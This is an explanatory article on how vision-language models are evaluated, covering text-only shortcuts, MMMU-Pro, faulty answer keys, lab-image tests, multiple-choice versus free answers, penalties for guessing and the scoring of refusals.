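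All three models had failed every remaining question without the image. With it, they scored between 67.1% and 72.8% on MMMU-Pro, far more than guessing again would give, so they must have used the images. On MicroVQA they scored between 15.4% and 23.2%, which is about chance. These scores are biased downward because the filter keeps only questions that the models guessed wrong from the text. If an image is too hard to read and a model falls back on the same guess, it will be wrong again.

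### When a text-only score matters

A high text-only score can reflect real knowledge. Someone who knows geography can name the capital of Nebraska without a map, and a doctor who has read the case history often has a likely diagnosis before looking at the scan. Whether the benchmark result is still valid depends on what it is meant to show.

Right answers from the text alone are evidence of expert knowledge, provided that they come from knowledge of the subject. On that condition, GPT-4V's 53.6% on MMMU is still a valid result, but it mostly measures what the model can do with the text. Only the gain from adding the images is evidence that a model can read them. ReXVQA fails completely as a test of image reading, because a model that has never received an X-ray can come first.

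Contamination undermines both claims. A model that has memorised the answer to a question about one patient's scan may have learned nothing that would help with the next patient. Clues in a question's wording don't help outside the test either.

How much the images add also matters when choosing between models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score nearly the same on MedXpertQA-MM, 65.5% and 65.9%, but the images added 21.6 points for GPT-5.1 and 16.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 may be the better choice when the scan contradicts the history. The gain also varies by subject, from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, so an average can hide subjects in which the images barely matter.

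A model that can answer a question without the image does not necessarily ignore the image when given it, since it may both know the answer and see it there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's replies with and without the image, but treats a match only as indirect evidence, because the output alone does not show what the model relied on. A more direct test is to edit the image so that the correct answer changes, as HallusionBench does.

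## MMMU-Pro and what scores near 90% mean

Language models could answer many MMMU questions from the text alone, so several of MMMU's creators built a harder version. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) changed which questions are included, how many answer options they have and how the model receives them. Leading models now score about 90% on MMMU-Pro, and one evaluator has stopped running it.

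### Three changes to MMMU

To find questions that didn't need their images, the team gave only the text to four open language models, including Llama 3 70B. Each model had to answer every question ten times, even if it replied that it needed the image. The team dropped a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times. One MMMU question, for example, shows a cartoon about the Grange, an American farmers' movement, and asks which group supported it most. Llama 3 70B answered "Western farmers" from its knowledge of history.

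The team then drew 60 of the remaining questions in each of the 30 subjects. Reviewers removed 70 with no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730. The filter kept questions that only two of the four models could answer, and like SEED-Bench's filter, it became less effective as models improved.

The second change raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra wrong options, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed them twice. Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with up to ten.

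For the third change, annotators displayed each question on a screen, varying the background, font and text size, and took a photograph or screenshot of it. In this vision-only version, the model has to read the question and options from the same image that contains the diagram or photograph. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ordinary ten-option version and the vision-only version.

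### Which change cost the most

Scores on MMMU-Pro were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on the MMMU validation questions. The table breaks down this drop for six models, calculated from the published scores. The vision-only column shows half the difference between scores on the two ten-option versions, because the official score averages the two.

| Model | MMMU score | Points lost to filtering | Points lost to extra options | Points lost to vision-only questions | Total fall |
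|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 4.6 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 4.4 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 5.2 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4% | 4.1 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 4.5 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 5.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 26.9 |

The extra options lowered scores the most, except for VILA, whose score fell as much on the vision-only questions. The filtering figures are less certain, because only a third of the MMMU-Pro questions come from the validation set and the others may differ in difficulty.

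GPT-4o lost 10.7 points when the extra options were added. If it had guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, fewer lucky guesses would explain about 5.7 of those points. The other five suggest that it had been ruling out weak options or that some of the new ones were plausible. Yue and colleagues report that models often choose the closest option when their own result doesn't match any of the options.

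In one of their examples, GPT-4o chose the right answer by luck. The question asks for the smallest safe diameter of a copper bar under a twisting load. Given the options 35.7, 45.7 and 55.7 mm, GPT-4o chose 35.7, which is correct, but its working was wrong. With six more options, it calculated 55.68 and chose 55.7. It made a different mistake the second time, and the new options did not mislead it, because 55.7 had been available the first time.

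The strongest models had little trouble with the vision-only version. GPT-4o's transcriptions of the questions were 92.3% similar to the original text, and telling it to write out the question before answering changed its score by only 0.3 points. It did reason less, averaging 258 tokens of analysis compared with 360 in the ordinary version. VILA, however, dropped to 14.1%, barely above the 12.4% for random guessing.

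In a sample of 60 errors that GPT-4o made on the vision-only questions, 46% came from faulty reasoning, 27% from faulty perception and 25% from missing knowledge. None came from misreading the text. Yuan and colleagues found the same order in Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on MMGist, their selection from 18 benchmarks: 41.5% reasoning, 22.8% perception and 17.9% knowledge.

### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% in November 2026, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. In Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* table of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 90.64%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI then stopped testing new models on MMMU-Pro because it considered the benchmark saturated.

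These scores come from different versions of the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis uses 1,730 questions with ten options each and lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. Vals AI describes a four-option version of about 1,700 questions and limits answers to 8,192 tokens, or 16,384 for models in a "thinking" mode. Both give a model one attempt per question, and neither reports the official average over both ten-option versions.

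The results fit Vals AI's description. Vals AI gives GPT-4o 64.01%, close to the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues measured with four options and far from the 54.0% with ten. After a correction for guessing, 90.64% with four options and 89% with ten both correspond to solving about 87% of the questions. The ten-option result is probably more impressive, since the extra options lowered GPT-4o's score by more than guessing alone would explain.

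Vals AI estimates an error of about 1 point on each score. Two independent scores would therefore have to differ by about 2.8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, but the top ten models in its ranking are only 2.4 points apart. By that standard, Claude Fable 5.1 is clearly ahead only of the models ranked 13th or lower. Comparing results question by question could separate the models better, because they all answered the same questions, but the total scores alone don't allow that comparison.

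The scores have also nearly stopped rising. The November 2025 version of Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 87.51% on the Vals AI test, and ten months of newer models added about three points. That gain is a poor measure of how much the models improved, because there were few questions left that they could newly get right. In the pool of 23,250 questions that Yuan and colleagues examined, which includes MMMU and MMMU-Pro, 12 models averaged over 90% on nearly half of the questions.

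The gaps between models widen when the easy questions are removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.6 points in the Vals AI table, and by 15.3 points on the expert questions that remained after MMGist's filtering.

### Comparing the models with people

Vals AI concludes that the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts. It uses the college seniors' range from the original MMMU, which is a different set of questions. Yue and colleagues published separate estimates for MMMU-Pro:

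| Test | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (measured) | 76.2% | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| MMMU-Pro, four options (estimated) | 75.4% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options (estimated) | 73.0% | 80.8% | 85.4% |

Yue and colleagues made these estimates by reusing students' earlier answers to the 577 questions that MMMU-Pro shares with MMMU, rather than having students take MMMU-Pro. For the middle ten-option estimate, they counted the 462 correct answers among the 532 that came with a written solution. They treated the other 45 answers as guesses and credited four of them, which gives 466 out of 577, or 80.8%.

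The formula uses the rate at which students left out their solutions (45/577, or about 8%) as the success rate for guesses. A rate of one in ten would make more sense, but it would change the three estimates by at most about 0.6 points.

A bigger assumption is that students who wrote out a solution would give the same answer with six more options, or with the question in a photograph. That is plausible for a calculation, but less so for a question about concepts, where they might switch to one of the new options. The ten-option estimates may therefore be somewhat high.

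The best models clearly beat the middle estimate, by about eight points in both formats. Claude Fable 5.1's two-point lead over the highest four-option estimate is too small to mean much. The middle estimates range from 72.8% in health and medicine to 88.4% in business, so a higher overall score does not mean a model leads in every subject.

### One model, several scores

The same model can score very differently under two evaluators, even with the same number of options. Vals AI reports 83.18% for GPT-5.1, 81.34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.51% for Gemini 3 Pro. The three models rank in the same order in the four-option tests by Asadi and colleagues, but Vals AI's scores are 6.5 to 13.3 points higher. Those gaps are far larger than the 2.4 points that separate Vals AI's top ten.

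The prompt may account for part of this. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step raised its score on the ten-option version from 42.7% to 55.0%. But the same instruction lowered LLaVA-OneVision-72B's score by 17 points on the vision-only questions in art and design.

Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. Yuan and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high effort. The models' average on expert questions rose from 53.9% at low effort to 60.1% at high effort, while their average on visual perception rose from 59.2% to 60.7%. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at its "max" setting and both Gemini 4 models at "medium", so their near-tie does not show which would do better with equal effort.

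The two benchmarks are also easy to confuse. The 62.16% that Vals AI lists for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o is an MMMU-Pro score. It is not comparable to the 69.1% that GPT-4o scored on MMMU, because filtering the questions alone lowered the model's score by 4.4 points.

Three models in the Vals AI table score much lower than their relatives, and the likely causes differ:

- *Qwen 3.5 Plus* scored 22.77%, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. Both used about 7,600 tokens per question, so a length limit is an unlikely cause. Missing images would not explain it either, because other models score 45% to 50% without them. Unreadable answers are a better candidate. MMMU's original software picks a random option when it finds no answer, which would produce a score close to this one, but Vals AI does not state how it treats such cases.
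- *Claude Haiku 4.5* scored 46.07%. It also did badly on the expert questions in MMGist, with 31.6% compared with 49.2% for GPT-5 mini, so it may really be weak at such questions. However, both tests cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, which could have lowered both scores.
- *Grok 4.5* scored 61.79%, 21 points below Grok 4.3. It took almost 12 minutes per question, the longest of all 93 models, although it used fewer tokens than Grok 4.3. Failed or interrupted requests could explain both the delay and the low score.

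The scoring of unreadable answers is easy to change. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, revised the software to mark them wrong. A model with formatting problems then scores near zero rather than near chance, which makes the fault easier to notice.

### How many answer keys are wrong?

As on POPE, wrong official answers would keep even a perfect model below 100%. Estimates of how far below vary widely.

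The lowest estimate of faulty answer keys comes from a manual review of 60 GPT-4o errors on the vision-only questions, one of which was caused by a faulty key. GPT-4o got about half of those questions wrong, which suggests that roughly 0.8% of all the questions have faulty keys and that the score ceiling is about 99%. But one case in 60 is weak evidence. The true share could be as high as 9% of GPT-4o's errors, which would put the ceiling near 95.5%. The review also misses any faulty key that matched GPT-4o's answer.

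Yuan and colleagues searched more systematically. Among the questions that had passed their other filters, they flagged suspicious ones using patterns in 12 models' answers, for instance when most models gave the same answer but it differed from the key. Five models then assessed each flagged question twice, and human experts checked those the models marked as faulty.

The experts confirmed 1,569 flawed questions, or 6.7% of the original pool. If MMMU-Pro had the same rate and a model got every flawed question wrong, its highest possible score would be about 93%. The real limit is probably higher. The 6.7% covers all 18 benchmarks and includes ambiguous questions, which a model can still get right. It also includes questions whose answers are hard for software to mark, which are less of a problem with multiple choice.

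Claude Fable 5.1 missed about 162 of the 1,730 questions. Under the two main estimates, between 15 and 117 of these could be flawed, or about a tenth to almost three quarters. The model has real room for improvement if the low estimate is right, but very little if the high one is. A question can also be sound even if every model fails it. Reviewers found defects in only 27.8% of the 695 questions in the pool that none of the 12 models ever answered correctly.

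The added options may also introduce errors. *JMMMU-Pro* used a language model to write wrong options for questions that originally had none, then had to correct some that could match the right answer through rounding or formatting. It also fixed mistakes in two existing questions, one of them on agriculture.

An MMMU-Pro question about a floor plan shows a different weakness. Its options include both "post and lintel system" and "trabeated system", which are two names for the same thing. Since only one option can be correct, a careful test-taker could rule out both without looking at the plan. GPT-4o noted that the terms were equivalent and chose "post and lintel system" anyway. (The official answer is "skeletal structure".)

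### Images from working scientists

Models that are almost tied on MMMU-Pro do far worse on images from laboratory work. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 tasks from life scientists' jobs, such as comparing bands on a gel, measuring features on a map of a DNA ring or counting cells. The model must write a short answer instead of choosing one. In a blind survey, scientists judged that 63% of the VIALS images resembled professional work, compared with 22% of those from the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test.

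The table compares VIALS with the Vals AI scores on MMMU-Pro. For the scores in the last column, the models could write code to crop, enlarge and measure the image.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, four options | VIALS, image only | VIALS, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.88% | 24.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.96% | 26.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.84% | 26.5% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.21% | 21.5% | 35.2% |
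| Kimi K3 | 88.15% | 20.9% | 64.2% |

These five models score within two points of each other on MMMU-Pro, but up to 31 points apart on VIALS with code. Without code, their VIALS scores are too close to rank, because with 161 tasks each score has an error of about 3.5 points.

Part of the drop from MMMU-Pro comes from the answer format. Guessing rarely works on open questions, and one misread value can make the answer wrong. One task asks for the difference between the largest and smallest yield of a type of immune cell across several plots, rounded to the nearest cell. The answer is 989, and a model that gets 950 has no list of options to check it against.

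Lau and colleagues describe the tasks as straightforward for scientists in the right field. The experts who tested them took an average of 16 minutes per task, including time to write a justification. The team kept a task only if the experts gave the same answer or later reached a consensus, so VIALS has no human score to compare with the models' 26.5%.

A language model sorted the errors by their main cause. Miscounting and mismeasuring was the largest category for every model, at 28% to 42% of errors. Wrongly applied scientific principles accounted for 2% to 6%, and invented findings for at most 4.3%. In one case of invention, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the three hydrogen bonds that form in a protein and added three that do not exist.

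That last figure probably understates how much missing knowledge matters. Another 14% to 22% of errors came from misreading the conventions of a plot, tree or map, which scientists learn as part of their training. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol named the wrong shared group for two bacteria because it judged by how close together they appeared on a family tree instead of how the branches connected.

The gains from code show that models can avoid many of these mistakes without learning more biology. However, the models used between 10 and 432 times as many tokens to achieve those gains. The surrounding software also affects the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in OpenAI's Codex and 40.4% in another program, OpenCode.

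The models' confidence ratings were also unreliable. Without code, even answers rated "high" or "very high" confidence were right at most 30% of the time. The best models solved about 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but under 17% all three times.

Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, VIALS-AA, in which models always have code and a task counts only if all three attempts are correct, so its scores are not comparable with either VIALS column above. Artificial Analysis also runs Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, in which a model has to read architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans and produce the documents a professional would deliver.

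Newer tests with expert documents vary in how much they depend on images. Surge AI's GDP.pdf tests models on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Artificial Analysis supplies the extracted text of every page along with the page images, so a model could meet some of the criteria from the text alone.

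## Guessing, refusing and the cost of fixed options

A random guess earns the point one time in four on a question with four options, but almost never on a VIALS question that requires a cell count. Fixed options therefore raise scores, and they also reward guessing by a model that lacks the answer.

### How much of a score is luck

Testers can estimate the lucky share of a score and subtract it. If a model has an accuracy of *a* on questions with *k* options, its score after this correction for guessing is

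*s* = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the MMMU test questions. If every question had four options and the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have known about 41% of the answers, since (0.557 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.41. It would have guessed on the other 59% and got a quarter of those right, which accounts for the remaining 15 points.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, so it can overestimate what a model with partial knowledge knows outright. If a model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it guesses right half the time and can score 55.7% while knowing only 11% of the answers outright. The formula can also underestimate knowledge. A model that knows 60% of the answers and picks a tempting distractor on all the rest scores 60%, which the formula reduces to 47%.

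Fixed options can raise scores by more than random guessing would. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) examined six video benchmarks in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* A simple procedure that used only the wording of the question and options, with no AI model, beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash, given the same text but no video, beat chance by 6.2 to 27.6 points. The correction does not remove these gains, because they come from clues in the text, general knowledge or memorised answers.

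Subtracting chance is still useful for comparisons. After subtracting it from Gemini's scores with and without the video, Piercy and colleagues found that the model kept an average of 29% of its accuracy without the video. The uncorrected figure was 51%, which could be misread as meaning that half the questions didn't need a video.

### The same questions without options

They then removed the options and had Gemini answer in its own words. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated each answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option, and a rating of 80 or more counted as correct. In a separate check, a language model matched each free answer to the closest option. The corrected scores in the table use each benchmark's own chance level.

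| Benchmark | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Own words, Claude as judge | Own words, GPT as judge | Own words, matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 83% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 76% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 79% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 60% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 75% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
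| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 64% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

Accuracy fell by 10.5 to 58 points. Lucky guesses could explain the whole drop on QBench-Video, where many questions have only two or three options. On the other five benchmarks, the drop was larger than lucky guesses would explain.

EgoSchema's 58-point drop probably has more to do with how the answers were marked than with Gemini's ability. Claude rated Gemini's answers there 58 out of 100 on average, so many were partly right but fell short of 80. Matching them to the options brought the score within 7 points of the original. On the other benchmarks, matched answers scored 8 to 19 points below the scores with options. This gap is better evidence that seeing the options helps. However, a vague answer can match the right option by luck, and the matching model found no suitable option for 5% to 13% of the answers.

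Across all the systems tested, changing the judge also shifted the score for the same answers by up to 11.9 points. Neither judge was always stricter. Claude gave Gemini higher scores than the other judge did on five benchmarks and a lower score on EgoSchema. Rerunning the same judge hardly changed the results.

To find out when the options help, Piercy and colleagues tested three video agents, systems that search a video in several steps before answering. They let each agent search without the options and revealed them only for the final answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the agent scored within 3.4 points of its result when it had the options from the start. The options evidently help an agent choose an answer much more than they help it find the relevant part of the video.

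Weaker models can lose almost all of their score when answer options are removed. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) tests whether models can follow a character through a long video, for instance by describing each of the character's outfits in order. LLaVA-NeXT-Video fell from 23.3% with options to 2.9% without them, InternVL2 from 38.0% to 13.0%, and a Qwen model from 37.2% to 19.2%. None of their 151 free answers was completely right, so their scores without options came entirely from half-right answers. Gemini's drop was smaller.

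The free answers also revealed hallucinations that the fixed options had hidden, since a model that has to pick a listed answer can't make up its own. Invented outfits made up 81% of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's failures and 72% of InternVL2's.

### Does the ranking change?

A drop in scores would matter less if it affected all models equally. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked seven models on three image benchmarks, first with answer options and then without them. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both and −1 if every pair is reversed.

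| Benchmark | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in the same order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.09 | 55% |
| HRBench-4K | 0.52 | 76% |
| V\*Bench | 0.67 | 83% |

On A-OKVQA, the multiple-choice ranking was barely better than chance at predicting which of two models would give better free answers. Formatting may explain some of this, since changing labels and punctuation on the same benchmark moved one model from second-last to first. The free-answer ranking also has a weakness, because a language model marked the answers and the team did not systematically compare its marks with human ones.

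Changing the question format does not always change how models rank. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) rewrote the questions of MME and GQA, another image benchmark, as statements and tested which statement each model gave the highest probability. The scores of three small open models changed, but their ranking did not. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of seven models, because three models can be ranked in only six ways.

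### The case for keeping the options

Benchmarks still use multiple choice despite these criticisms because a simple program can check answers against a key cheaply and consistently, without a judge. Fu and colleagues chose yes/no questions for MME, arguing that marking by GPT or by people can be inaccurate and subjective. The 11.9-point difference between Piercy and colleagues' two judges supports their argument.

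*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a trade-off between open questions, which are easy to write but hard to mark accurately, and multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark but need good distractors. It offers a tool that turns open questions into multiple-choice ones. *LongVQUBench* (2026), which uses GPT-5 to mark free-form answers about video quality, also reports that varied wording and partial answers make reliable marking difficult.

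The best evidence for automatic judges comes from text-only evaluation. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removed the options from two sets of exam questions and had language models grade responses against the correct answer. The models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other, and even a model with 4 billion parameters did nearly as well.

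Descriptions of videos are harder to mark than short exam answers. In the outfit test, a person re-marked 20 of the free-form answers, and agreement with the judge was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed only about whether an answer deserved half credit or none, so the disagreements do not undermine the finding that no answer was completely right.

Fixed options also leave some marking problems. The official software for QBench-Video accepts only a bare letter, such as "A". When Gemini answered without the video, 562 of its 868 replies put the letter in parentheses, and it scored 17.3%, far below chance. Software that also accepted letters in parentheses scored the same run at 50.8%.

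### When bluffing pays

Removing the answer options makes lucky guesses rarer, but guessing can still raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday. It has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it names a date, but is certain to score zero if it answers "I don't know".

That article accompanies a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which sets out the arithmetic. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then guessing earns *p* points on average and never costs anything. If a wrong answer instead costs 1 point, guessing earns on average

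*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only when *p* is above one half. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. A tester who wants answers only above 75% confidence should deduct 3 points per error, and one who sets the threshold at 90% should deduct 9.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right by chance, and scores 70 with 30 errors. If each error deducts 1 point, the first model still scores 60 and the second drops to 40.

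The correction for guessing is a mild version of the same penalty. Deducting 1/3 of a point per error on four-option questions gives a blind guess an average score of zero, and a model that answers every question scores exactly *s*. But a test-taker who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing. If every model answers every question, the correction lowers their scores without changing their order.

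Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, most of them for text, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests also train them to guess rather than abstain. They propose stating the required confidence and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can answer only when its confidence is high enough.

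The arithmetic is correct, but the paper does not test how much these scores contribute to hallucination. A model could guess when a test requires a letter and still admit uncertainty in ordinary use. The experiments on unanswerable pictures, described below, suggest that the format affects how often models decline to answer.

None of the four 2023 suites rewards an honest "I don't know" over a guess:

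| Suite | What happens if a model declines |
|---|---|
| MME | The reply counts as wrong because it doesn't begin with yes or no |
| MMBench | The reply counts as wrong because it matches no option |
| SEED-Bench | The model can't decline, because the software takes the option it rates most likely |
| MMMU | The software picks a random option, so a refusal earns about a quarter of a point on average |

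Newer work often still counts refusals as errors. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) marks any reply as incorrect if the software can't find an option letter in it.

### Refusals that cost GPT-4V points

A model may also decline to answer because of its developer's rules, not uncertainty. Each question in MME's celebrity subtask marks an actor's face with a red box and asks whether the actor has a certain name. GPT-4V declined to answer questions about individuals and scored 0 out of 200, although random yes/no answers would have scored about 75. Fu and colleagues report that it also lost points on artworks because it declined some questions about private art collections.

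GPT-4V scored zero on celebrities because it refused to answer, which is much of the reason it ranked tenth in perception, with 1,409 points. Random answers about the celebrities would have moved it up to eighth, and matching the best celebrity score, 179, would have put it second. Even a perfect 200 would have left it slightly behind the leader, WeMM.

On MMBench the effect was smaller, because celebrities are only part of one of its 20 abilities. GPT-4V refused in 1.8% of all passes, and 74% of the questions it refused were about celebrities. Liu and colleagues estimated the largest possible loss by counting every refused question as correct:

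| Model | MMBench score | Score if all refusals had been right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4V | 74.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 70.2% | 72.6% |

GPT-4V lost at most 1.9 points, but that was enough to decide whether it ranked above or below Qwen-VL-Max. Neither benchmark's score distinguishes a model that can't recognise an actor from one whose developer doesn't want it to name people.

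### Pictures with no right answer

Some visual tests reward declining by including questions that have no right answer. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) defines three kinds. Suppose a photograph shows an apple:

- *The right answer is missing:* the question asks which fruit this is, and the options are banana, pear and plum.
- *The options don't fit:* the question is the same, but the options are Monday, Tuesday and Friday.
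- *The question doesn't fit the picture:* it asks for the colour of the bus.

Each unsolvable question has a solvable counterpart. The strictest measure, which *Dr. No* (2026) also reports, is dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers the solvable question correctly and declines the unsolvable one. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero, so dual accuracy exposes a fixed habit of response, as MME's accuracy+ does.

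Other tests add an option for rejecting the other choices. UNK-VQA includes "Unanswerable", and *IMUG-Bench* (2026) always offers "None of the above" as a fifth choice. Such answers are easy to mark, but the extra option signals to the model that the question may have no answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) makes a related objection to tests that ask a model directly whether a question is answerable, because they do not show whether it would decline to answer unprompted.

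Listing only ordinary answers seems to make models decline less often. In *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o declined 57.1% of unanswerable questions about recognisable, real-world subjects when it had options and 89.2% when it had none. But declining more often is not always an improvement. LLaVA went from answering every question to answering none when the options were removed, which suggests that it was reacting to the format rather than to the pictures.

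In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a set of 553 questions from ten MMMU subjects, mostly in science and engineering, and made about half of them unanswerable. They covered or blurred the necessary part of the image, rewrote the question to ask for something unavailable, or added a contradiction. They tested models with a standard prompt, which left them free to decline, and with a stricter one that stated consequences for wrong answers.

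| Model | Answerable questions right, standard prompt | Unanswerable questions declined, standard prompt | Answerable questions right, strict prompt | Unanswerable questions declined, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.3% | 4.9% | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 1.2% | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 4.0% | 47.3% | 18.2% |

Under the standard prompt, the models almost never declined to answer. All three scored higher with this prompt on the answerable questions, so it would look better than the strict prompt on a benchmark that included only those questions. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, GPT-5's total over the whole test would be negative under both prompts, but closer to zero under the strict one.

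The models seem to have had more information about their uncertainty than they used. When Madhusudhan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to add a confidence rating from 1 to 5, without the warning about errors, it declined 39.0% of the unanswerable questions. Telling it to reason step by step made no difference (it declined 4.8%).

They also had a second copy of the model check each answer and replace doubtful ones with "I don't know". With this check, Claude declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions but got only 38.2% of the answerable ones right. No system they tested exceeded 65% on both kinds of question. They conclude that models need training in when to decline, not better prompts or more checking. But the strict prompt raised Claude's rate by 40 points, so prompts do help, even if they do not solve the problem.

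Some of the altered questions may still have been answerable, because two models from the same families as those tested helped to screen them and people checked only a sample. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, but newer models probably still tend to answer questions that have no answer, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored poorly on the unanswerable questions in MMOOC.

A model may also learn to recognise an artificial edit instead of the missing evidence. TUBench makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports that a simple classifier could tell from the image alone, with over 99% accuracy, whether an item was answerable. The paper's own test uses unedited photographs that don't show what the question asks about. Recognising edits would make a model decline more often, so it can't explain why the models in Madhusudhan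 and colleagues' test declined so rarely.

### Guessing about facts

AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall but not vision, shows why it can help to report errors and refusals separately. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives refusals zero. The resulting index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Under this rule, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident.

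When the test came out, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A later ranking by Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its score of 43 means it got roughly 24% wrong.

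The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guessed wrong instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1's two scores imply a rate of roughly 73%, since it answered about 24 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined about 9. A model that also answered 67% correctly but guessed on only a tenth of the rest would give about three wrong answers per 100 questions. Its index would be about 64 instead of 43, even though the two models would have the same accuracy.

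A model can have a low rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate in the later ranking, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. These figures also don't measure how often the same models guess about pictures. Testers could calculate that rate for any visual benchmark that lets models decline, if they record refusals separately from wrong answers.
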